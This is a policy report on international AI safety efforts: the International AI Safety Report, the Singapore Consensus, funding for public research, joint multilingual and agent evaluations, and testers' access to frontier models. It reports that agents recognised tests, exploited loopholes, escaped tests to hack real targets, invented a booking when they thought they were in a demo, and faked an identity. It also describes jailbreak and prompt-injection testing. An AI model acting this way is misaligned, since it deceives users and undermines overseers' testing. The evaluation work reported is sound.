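The *International AI Safety Report* is the most prominent attempt to give governments a shared set of facts. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it after the Bletchley summit (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). The British institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

More than 30 people wrote the Report's second edition, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. Specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of panel members' countries includes China, Kenya and Brazil but not the United States. The companies that reviewed the draft included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.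 The writers had the final say. Under the rules, contributors were asked to work towards a consensus, but the Report could note any dissenting views that remained.

The Report makes no policy recommendations. It covers risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves wider social effects to others, including the UN's scientific panel. Its main conclusions in February were:

- Capabilities were still improving, but unevenly. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, while leading models still failed at some simple tasks.
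- Testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognised a test or exploited loopholes in it. Testers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities.
- Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.
- Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks, but it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.
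- Existing models lacked the capabilities to escape human control for good, though they were improving in relevant areas.
- No single safeguard was reliable, so developers should use several layers, and societies should prepare for some of them to fail.

The Report also describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may choose measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. The Report illustrates the problem, because it covers only evidence published before December 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Readers of the February edition would not have expected such an attack so soon, although it doesn't refute the conclusion about human control, which concerned situations with no clear way to regain it. Two shorter updates came out between editions in 2025, and the second, *Second key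 update* (2025), is on the Australian government's website.

Governments use the Report as a reference. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the second edition, and *International AI safety report 2026*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the Report as information to support policymaking. The Report was also the subject of the Ottawa meeting in June.

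But there seems to be no public evidence that the Report led any government to write a law, set a condition of sale or refuse to buy a model. For example, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw highlighted evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments in his foreword, but the summit that India hosted the same month produced an entirely voluntary declaration. The Report makes it harder for ministers to claim that experts haven't identified a risk, but it gives them no new reason to confront a developer.

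### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has concentrated on safety research. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries to agree on what safety researchers should study. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), combined proposals from the first International AI Safety Report with existing research agendas, including those of the British institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

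A second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The organisers sent all participants a draft and revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments. The result was *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The steering committee included scientists from Tsinghua University and Berkeley and a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Few other texts on AI safety have contributors from so many competing American and Chinese companies. Members of the British, Korean and Japanese institutes and the EU's AI Office also contributed.

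The organisers achieved this partly by leaving out policy and emphasising "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing research. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but cooperate on safety information. Their examples of such areas in AI include risk thresholds, evaluations and ways to verify that a company is keeping its commitments.

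The 2026 edition groups research into assessing risks, developing safer systems, controlling them once they are in use, and making society more resilient. The organisers gave resilience its own heading after a year in which misuse and malfunctions showed that prevention has limits. The most urgent topics include tests that still work when a model recognises them, safeguards that users can't strip from open-weight models, and ways to check the AI systems developers now use to supervise other AI. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more permissions than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

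The glossary may be as useful as the list of priorities. It separates *validation* (checking whether the developer built the right system) from *verification* (checking whether the system meets its specification). A regulator that confused the two could approve a model that meets a dangerous specification. However, the definitions apply only within the text, and nobody has to adopt them.

No developer appears to have said publicly that it moved staff or computing power because of the Consensus, and such an effect would be hard to prove. If Anthropic works on one of the priorities, it may be following its own research agenda, which the 2025 text drew on. The Consensus is more likely to influence funders without a research agenda of their own, such as ministries and foundations, and its influence would show up in their calls for research proposals.

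### Who pays for public research

The UK-led Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Canadian and Australian public bodies, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several foundations also support it. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60, in fields ranging from mathematics to economics. As well as money, winners can get computing power and advice from the institute's researchers.

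The number of applications suggests that money, rather than talent, is the immediate constraint. The organisers had planned a second round for the summer, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. But the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

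Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in 2024 with C\$50 million over five years. The institute pledged C\$1 million to the Alignment Project, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The institute's research programme is giving four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project \$165,000 each for a year, according to CIFAR's *Four new Canadian research projects join the UK-led international AI Alignment Project*.

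Canada has put far more into LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025. LawZero began with 15 staff and \$30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C\$300 million from Canada and Germany. Canada is contributing C\$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a computing centre in Canada.

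LawZero is building *Scientist AI*, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system could also supervise another company's AI agent by estimating the probability that the agent's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate is too high.

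A developer could adopt such a guardrail without redesigning its own model, so LawZero could plausibly influence frontier developers. There is no public sign yet that any of them uses it. The ministers who announced the funding talked at least as much about "sovereign AI capacity" and technological sovereignty as about other companies' models, and they could consider the project a success even if no American developer adopted the system.

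Singapore's Digital Trust Centre started in 2022 with S\$50 million for research on trustworthy technology in general, and the government made it the country's AI safety institute in 2024. Comparable figures are harder to find for Korea and Japan, whose institutes do testing and guidance as well as research.

Much of this work also depends on one person, Bengio. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, helped steer the Singapore Consensus, founded LawZero and sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, which gave LawZero a grant. His reputation probably helped get several governments to cooperate. But if his approach to safety is wrong, the error could affect several public programmes.

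### What the developers spend

Anthropic reported \$8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, or about \$49 million a day, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The Alignment Project's entire £27 million would cover less than one day of these expenses, and the C\$300 million for LawZero would cover four or five days.

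This comparison exaggerates the gap in safety research, because most developers' computers also serve customers and train new models. Anthropic did not state in its draft prospectus how much it spends on safety research. But The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic used 6% of its AI research and development computing power for safety in a sample week in July. If research and development accounted for only a tenth of Anthropic's computing bill, 6% of that would be about \$54 million in six months, more than the Alignment Project has raised in total.

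Public programmes are therefore unlikely to succeed by running larger versions of the companies' experiments. They have a better chance with ideas that are cheap to test, like inoculation prompting, or with subjects that no company has much reason to study. For instance, a publicly funded university loses nothing by showing that a developer's safeguards fail, a result the developer itself would gain little from publishing.

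### Results that don't carry over

Most outside researchers can retrain only open-weight models and the older closed models that companies offer for fine-tuning. Findings may not carry over from one model to another. Even in the simple Spanish experiment, suppressing the Spanish made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to use capitals, but not the smaller Qwen model.

The difference could be greater at the frontier. Bengio and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Claude 4.6 recognised so often that it was being tested that the outside testers couldn't draw reliable conclusions about its behaviour. A researcher who tests a method on a model too weak to notice the test won't see this problem. Only the developer, or an institute with access to the latest model, can find out whether the method still works on it.

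Research on open-weight models is still directly useful for making them safer. A non-frontier country can study these models more thoroughly than any others, and the Singapore Consensus makes the safety of open-weight models a priority.

### Findings that are unsafe to publish

A paper that shows how to remove a model's safeguards helps attackers as well as developers, especially if the model is open-weight, because its developer can't fix the copies already in use. Results on biological weapons are even riskier to publish, because the details that would convince a sceptical scientist may be the ones a terrorist needs.

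Biologists have also had to decide how to handle dangerous findings. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing research on how H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. He got the licence and published. An AI researcher can report a dangerous finding privately to the developer and an AI safety institute instead of publishing it, but then other governments and customers can't act on it, and the researcher has to trust the company to fix the problem without public pressure.

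### Methods that developers ignore or use for something else

Developers can read published safety methods for free, but using them can delay a release, require more computing power or make a product refuse more requests. The Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to adopt them. It is most explicit about child sexual abuse imagery, where it describes the science as comparatively mature and the main obstacles as standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can remove.

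The methods that developers adopt most readily tend to improve the product too. Direct preference optimization can make a chatbot less harmful, and it also makes it more pleasant to use. Customers hesitate to use unreliable agents, so a method that makes agents more reliable can also lead companies to deploy them sooner and give them more to do. Whether the world ends up safer depends on whether the safety gain is larger than the added risk from earlier and wider deployment, and nobody has measured this for any of the methods discussed here.

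Researchers also can't control what others build on their work. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio, working in Montreal, published a technique called *attention* that helped a translation program focus on the relevant words in a sentence. Three years later researchers at Google built the transformer around it, and most of today's frontier models are transformers. Attention made models more capable rather than safer, and it has probably influenced AI development more than any other research published from a non-frontier country.

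## Shared evaluation tools and joint testing

Countries without frontier models can also publish tests for others to run. A developer that uses such a test before release may find a flaw its own staff would have missed, and regulators in several countries can check the same model in the same way. But two laboratories can easily get different scores for the same model on the same test, so they also need to agree on how to run it.

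### The parts of an evaluation

Cybersecurity testers often use *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which a model has to find a hidden string of text, for example by breaking weak encryption. An evaluation of this kind has five parts:

- the task set, which is the collection of problems and the files that go with them;
- the software that gives each problem to the model, runs the commands the model writes and returns the output;
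- the tools, attempts and computing budget that the testers allow;
- the grader, which may be a simple program, a person or another AI model;
- the statistics that turn many results into a score.

In 2025, members of the International Network, which links national AI institutes, varied several of these parts while keeping the others constant. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the task set made the biggest difference. One model averaged 67.5% on Intercode's 79 tasks but 10.5% on Cybench's 40 professional-level tasks. Faulty tasks also lowered the scores. The instructions for one Intercode task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of missing files and similar bugs in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the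 other's.

Tools and budgets mattered less. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, both models usually found another way to run them, such as starting Python from the command line. But on Intercode, one model then used about 13 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and the other about 120 times as many. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes.

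When a model attempts each task several times, its score depends on how testers count the attempts. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others. All 45 count as solved if a single success is enough, but each counts only in part if testers average the attempts.

Testers also choose the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while the other model's score changed much less. The setting can distort some evaluations but not others. South Korea's institute found no significant effect when it varied the temperature in tests of fraud and data leaks.

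The effect of the software is clearest in a joint test by institutes in Singapore and South Korea, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The institutes gave three models the same 12 scenarios, such as handling a refund or scheduling a meeting, and ran each scenario ten times per model. They used the same criteria and the same AI model as grader, but each built its own software. On the six scenarios Singapore wrote, one model did everything correctly in 58.3% of runs on Singapore's software and 35.0% on South Korea's. That model was also the most accurate overall in Singapore's results, while a different model came first in South Korea's.

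These two institutes ranked the models differently even though they had agreed on the scenarios, criteria and grader. Countries that want to accept each other's audits could also get conflicting results, even after agreeing on how to test.

Graders can disagree about what a result means. In one scenario, an agent had to summarise bug reports without revealing secrets. It read only the titles, so it never saw the secrets. The AI grader marked the agent as safe, but a human reviewer said the criterion didn't apply because the agent had not faced the risk.

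The choice of statistic can make the same runs look good or bad. The model that did everything correctly in 58.3% of Singapore's runs met 91.3% of the individual correctness criteria. A developer would presumably rather quote the higher figure, but a customer who needs the whole task done should look at the lower one.

### Inspect and Project Moonshot

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released *Inspect*, its software for running evaluations, as open-source code in May 2024. Inspect separates a test into a dataset, a "solver" that runs the model and a "scorer" that grades the result. An institute in Nairobi can therefore replace the English questions with Kiswahili ones without changing the rest. Inspect also logs each run, which helps others work out whether the model failed or the task was broken.

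AISI maintains Inspect on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can propose a change, and the maintainers decide whether to accept it. A companion library, Inspect Evals, contains ready-made tests, many of them from outside contributors. AISI created it with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

Several organisations use Inspect. Baek and colleagues report that South Korea's institute ran its half of the data-leakage tests on it. In January 2026, METR, the non-profit that compared companies' safety frameworks, switched to Inspect for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete. In October 2025, the frontier developer Anthropic released Petri, a tool it built on Inspect that automatically probes models for bad behaviour.

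Anthropic's use of Inspect, Britain's testing software, is good evidence that a public institute outside the United States can influence how a frontier developer tests its models. No law required Anthropic to use Inspect, and it could have written its own software. But this doesn't show that Anthropic changed a model because of Inspect.

Britain also benefits from other countries' work. For the network's tests of hacking ability, AISI and its partners used a version of Cybench that the American institute had prepared.

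Singapore's *Project Moonshot* is an open-source toolkit that combines standard tests with *red teaming* (adversarial testing). The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that Singapore's media and technology regulator set up, launched it in May 2024. Its code is on GitHub, so outsiders can adapt it and propose additions. IBM and the Singaporean telecoms company Singtel were among the partners that advised on its design.

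Singapore's institute ran two of the network's joint exercises on Moonshot and published the test questions from one of them in its repository. There doesn't seem to be any public record of a frontier developer using Moonshot to test a model before release. Moonshot has probably had more influence on other institutes and on companies that build products from existing models.

### The joint exercises

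The network had held three joint exercises by July 2025, according to AISI. Singapore and South Korea then organised their data-leakage test as a follow-up.

| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages |
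| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, the UK, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | 699 English prompts, with full or partial translations into nine languages |
| Agents, July 2025 | The same nine members | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, and two for hacking | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and 119 hacking tasks |
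| Data leakage, June 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | Three unnamed models | 12 scenarios |

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the language exercise, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The network published the results of the agent exercise to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

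*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the language exercise. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. On average, human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards generally worked slightly better in English, but not for every risk. On privacy, results in the best non-English language were better than in English by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to trick the model. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half the answers to those prompts were acceptable for at least one of the models.

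In the agent exercise, the institutes checked whether models would refuse harmful requests, ignore instructions that an attacker had hidden in a file or website, and complete ordinary tasks without leaking information. The larger, closed model's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% depending on the language and averaged 46%. The smaller, open model's pass rate averaged 23%.

These figures are a poor measure of safety because they also depend on competence. An agent that failed an ordinary task because it couldn't use a tool got the same "fail" as one that leaked a password, and such technical failures were common. Incompetence could also make a model appear safe. Both models handled some hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's reviewers suspected that the models were less able to follow a malicious instruction in Farsi, since the models' tools also failed more often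 in that language. The reviewers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

Singapore and South Korea dealt with this problem by scoring safety and correctness separately. They also recorded how often a safety criterion didn't apply because the agent never reached the relevant step. A single score would have hidden the gap that South Korea's institute found when it tested one model on writing public help articles from internal records. The model met every correctness criterion but only 58.3% of the safety criteria.

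None of these results seems to have led a developer to change a model. The institutes were mainly trying to improve their methods. Vij and colleagues named the two models in the language exercise but did not say which model got which score, and the institutes kept the models' names secret in the later exercises. Anonymity probably makes it easier for institutes to cooperate, but it also prevents customers from using the results to choose a safer model.

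### Disagreements between people and AI judges

An AI judge can read thousands of transcripts quickly, so a trustworthy one would save institutes a lot of work. In the language exercise, the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rate in Japanese, at 18.9%. The judge often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model's answer mentioned legal concerns but also explained what the test would need. The judge rated the warning favorably, but the human reviewer thought the details encouraged the user to go ahead.

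The automated judges did worse when evaluating agents. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. People considered one request to move money from stolen accounts malicious, but the judges considered it harmless. Some judges also passed agents that began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while people failed them for starting. The judges were usually more lenient than people, though both judges were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

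Singapore and South Korea wrote narrower criteria for their 2026 test. They asked the judge whether an email contained an API key, a code that gives software access to an online service, rather than whether it contained "sensitive information". In a sample of transcripts, the judge and the human reviewers agreed on 99.3% of Singapore's criteria and 95.6% of South Korea's. The models and tasks were different from those of 2025, so the new criteria may not explain the whole improvement. Narrow criteria also help only when the testers know in advance what an agent might leak.

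A judge model can be consistent and still wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites large evaluations in which judges almost always repeated their earlier verdicts but were systematically biased. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), changing the judge model or its instructions made no real difference to its agreement with people in English, but adapting them helped in other languages. An institute that checks its judge only in English would miss the benefit of adapting it for other languages.

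### What sixty clean runs show

Suppose an institute runs a model 60 times and sees no failures. The true failure rate, $p$, could still be above zero. The chance of 60 clean runs is

$$(1-p)^{60}.$$

This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 4.9%, so the institute can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 5%. This upper bound is roughly $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of clean runs. If five institutes each have 60 clean runs, the total is 300 and the bound drops to about 1%, which would still allow 10,000 failures in a million uses.

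The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. In the Singapore–Korea test, one model was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs of its own scenarios, ten for each of six scenarios. If a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the nine repeats add no information, and the institute has only six independent observations. The upper bound is then about 39% rather than 5%.

More institutes wouldn't help in this extreme case if they all used the same six scenarios. If five institutes each wrote six of their own, they would have 30 observations and a bound of about 10%. Real models fall between these extremes, because repeated runs often give different results. But the comparison suggests a new member usually helps more by writing new tasks than by repeating old ones.

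The institutes also need to follow the same protocol. South Korea ran the same six scenarios and found the model fully safe in 59 of 60 runs. Adding the two sets together gives one failure in 120 runs and an upper bound of about 4%. But in South Korea's runs, 16 of the 290 safety checks didn't apply because the agent hadn't reached the relevant step, compared with none in Singapore's. The two institutes therefore measured slightly different things, so the combined figure is more precise than the evidence supports.

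### The network's new purpose

Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced that Britain would coordinate it. In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members say they have refocused on the science behind evaluation so that people can trust and adopt AI.

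The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member.

The American position is ambiguous. NIST, the American standards agency, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then called the AI Safety Institute, founded the network. But the United States isn't listed as a participant in the language or agent exercises. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) calls the United States a member "on paper", which seems slightly too harsh because American guidance has shaped the network's methods. The network's new name and purpose probably make membership easier for an administration that dislikes international AI governance.

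The network completed its first best-practice guide when it met in Seoul in July 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide is for independent evaluators and builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. The guide covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model, keep logs and fix bugs. The network plans to work next on guidance for other common problems, especially in testing agents.

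This guidance should make scores easier to compare, but governments would still have to decide how much risk is too much. Chatham House says the network isn't designed for political action, but thinks members could use it to share warnings and coordinate during a crisis. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings, so most members would have to act through some other body.

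Countries outside the network can cooperate with individual members. In November 2026, Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing AI testing methods and knowledge of the risks of advanced models, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement creates no legal obligations.

### What smaller countries add

A small institute can contribute without buying many chips. In the language exercise, Singapore ran the models for all ten languages, and the other institutes checked translations and marked the answers. The most valuable contribution was often a reviewer who spoke the language well. But some languages had very few reviewers, so their results depend heavily on one or two people's judgment.

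Reviewers notice things that a translation program misses. Models often refuse indirectly in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, because a blunt refusal would be impolite. A foreign grader could easily mistake these refusals for willingness to help.

Local law can change which answer is right. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. But Eliot's copyright in Canada had expired at the start of 2016, so helping was legal there, and marking the model down for it would have been a mistake.

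Countries also know how local fraud works, so they can write test cases that a developer in California might miss but local fraudsters would think of. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, along with the simulated tools an agent would need. Some of the tasks referred to M-Pesa, the country's mobile payment service. For the Hindi version, testers replaced M-Pesa with Airtel Money and, in other tasks, international bank account numbers with UPI, India's instant payment system. South Korea's scenarios included a rule against passing on residents' national registration numbers.

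This work is expensive because agents need working tools as well as translated questions. The agent exercise required about 1,200 translated tasks and 1,000 translated tools. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the matching tool, the agent could fail a task it was able to do. Farsi, which is written from right to left, was especially hard to check when mixed with computer code.

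### What limits sharing

Once an institute publishes its questions, developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident. In 2024, researchers at the American company Scale AI wrote new school maths problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, although the leading models' scores barely fell. The network drew many of its tasks from public collections, so its results carry the same risk. Institutes can keep some questions private and compare models' scores on the private and public questions.

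Some tests, like some safety research, are too dangerous to publish. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and for effective ways to defeat safeguards. When a test is kept secret, countries that can't build their own can ask for the score, the number of runs and an outline of the method, but they can't repeat the test and have to trust the institute that ran it.

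Some models recognise that they are being tested. This was rare in the Singapore–Korea scenarios, occurring only in a flight-booking task. In one run, the agent couldn't open the booking site, concluded that it was in a demonstration and invented the reservation. An agent in the 2025 exercise created a fake identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while warning that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had believed the application was real. Public tests may make the problem worse, because models could learn to recognise them during training.

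Institutes can make their tests more realistic, as Singapore and South Korea did by using plausible data and the kinds of connections that real agents use to reach email and databases. More realistic tests are also more dangerous. South Korea's system posted messages in a real Slack workspace, and one agent there created real calendar entries for a flight it hadn't confirmed. Some agents have escaped from tests and reached real targets, so testers need secure systems as well as good questions.

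Tests also quickly become too easy for newer models. The two models in the 2025 exercise succeeded in only about 10% of their attempts at Cybench. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the Cybench tasks it was given when allowed up to 30 attempts at each. Testers can no longer use Cybench to tell the best models apart, though they can still use it for weaker ones.

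A library such as Inspect Evals needs a steady supply of harder tasks as well as people to repair the old ones. Institutes can generate some variations automatically, for example by changing the names, files and passwords in a scenario before each run. This makes it harder for a model to memorise the answers, but it doesn't make the task more difficult. For harder tasks, institutes need experts who can still invent problems that the latest models fail to solve.

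## Evaluator access and what follows from a test result

Even an excellent test changes nothing unless the institute that built it has access to the model, preferably before release, and somebody with authority over the model acts on the result. When the model belongs to a foreign company, that company usually decides whether to grant access and whether to act.

### Who decides at each step

An outside test of an unreleased model goes through six steps:

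1. Access. The developer chooses the testers, the version they see and how long they have. Its home government can overrule it, as Washington did in June 2026.
2. Finding. The testers decide what to look for and what to report.
3. Interpretation. The developer decides how serious the finding is.
4. Response. The developer can retrain the model, strengthen the filters around it, restrict who may use it, postpone the release or do nothing.
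5. Retest. The developer decides whether the testers get to see the repaired version.
6. Release. The company's executives decide, unless a law gives a regulator a say.

The testers control only the second step. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests and fixes before the release decision. In the same report, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says test results are very hard to apply outside the specific settings of the test. A developer can therefore easily dismiss an unwelcome result.

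A developer's response to a test result also depends on how long each fix would take. Leads over competitors are now seldom much longer than three months, so a two-week delay can use up about a sixth of a developer's lead. Adjusting a filter takes much less time. A finding that arrives just before launch is therefore more likely to lead to a better filter than to a retrained model.

### Levels of access

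Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss some of its faults. They wanted auditors to be able to inspect and retrain the model, and to read documents about how the company made it. In practice there are roughly five levels of access.

| Level | What the tester can do | Who has it | Can the developer withdraw it? |
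|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the model like any customer | Anyone the developer accepts as a customer | Yes, by closing the account |
| Early access | Test the product before release, with its safeguards on | Selected institutes and private evaluators | Yes, by not offering the next model |
| Access without safeguards | Measure what the model can do when nothing stops it | The British and American institutes, for some models | Yes, in the same way |
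| Weights | Retrain the model and study its internal workings | Anyone, if the model is open-weight; otherwise hardly anyone outside the company | Not once the weights are public |
| A place inside the company | Use internal tools, question staff and follow training | Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Yes, subject to any contract |

Access without safeguards is important because a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack is little evidence of whether it could carry one out, and thieves who stole the weights could remove the refusals. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with some of the safeguards switched off, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Most governments have never had that much access from either company.

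### Which governments have access

Britain has the most access of any non-frontier country. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but neither is legally binding. As Schwab and colleagues point out, its AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Its early access to Claude Mythos had not extended to Mythos 5.1 by September 2026.

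Since August 2024, the American institute has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that cover major models before and after release. Japan's institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. ENISA negotiated its own access to Mythos 5.

Only the EU can require access to models, because its AI Office has the legal power to evaluate them, though this power may not apply while they are still being tested.

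Canada, Singapore, South Korea, India and Australia have institutes too, but none seems to have a guaranteed right to see unreleased models. Singapore's national strategy commits the government to testing frontier models. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's national research council had recently advertised for staff to evaluate such models. Neither step obliges a developer to supply a model.

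The Call for Control asks companies to give evaluators "sufficient access" but doesn't define the term. A company that offers only the public interface could claim to comply.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same promise. Later that month, at the White House, six American companies signed a voluntary accord that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

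Anthropic has moved faster. It first named the consulting firm Accenture, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since their partnership was announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

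Anthropic's arrangement with the non-profit METR looks stronger. Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

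METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but can also publish without permission. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

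Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer and may not, for example, hold its shares or take its money. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors in October. The company had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. An embedded evaluator learns much less if employees think they could lose their jobs for talking to the evaluator.

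Foreign governments have no formal role in this scheme. They can read what METR publishes, which may be more than their own institutes could find out, but they can't tell METR what to investigate. Anthropic compares the scheme to regulators stationing inspectors permanently in large banks, but a bank can't send those inspectors away, and they work for an authority with power over the bank.

### Findings that led to changes

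The best documented cases date from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the British and American institutes.

OpenAI asked the British institute to test its safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models that don't refuse requests, and the reasoning of its monitoring systems. The testers submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said the reports led to engineering fixes, changes in how it enforced its policies, and further training for the filters. Separately, the American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day.

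Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of its safeguards, along with models that had none. It said that one weakness the institutes found led it to restructure its safeguards to stop a whole class of attacks.

These accounts are good evidence of influence because they are specific, although the companies wrote them and might have found some of the faults without help. The repairs were also to filters and security, which a developer can change with little effort. There seems to be no public case in which an institute outside the United States got a developer to retrain a model or postpone its release.

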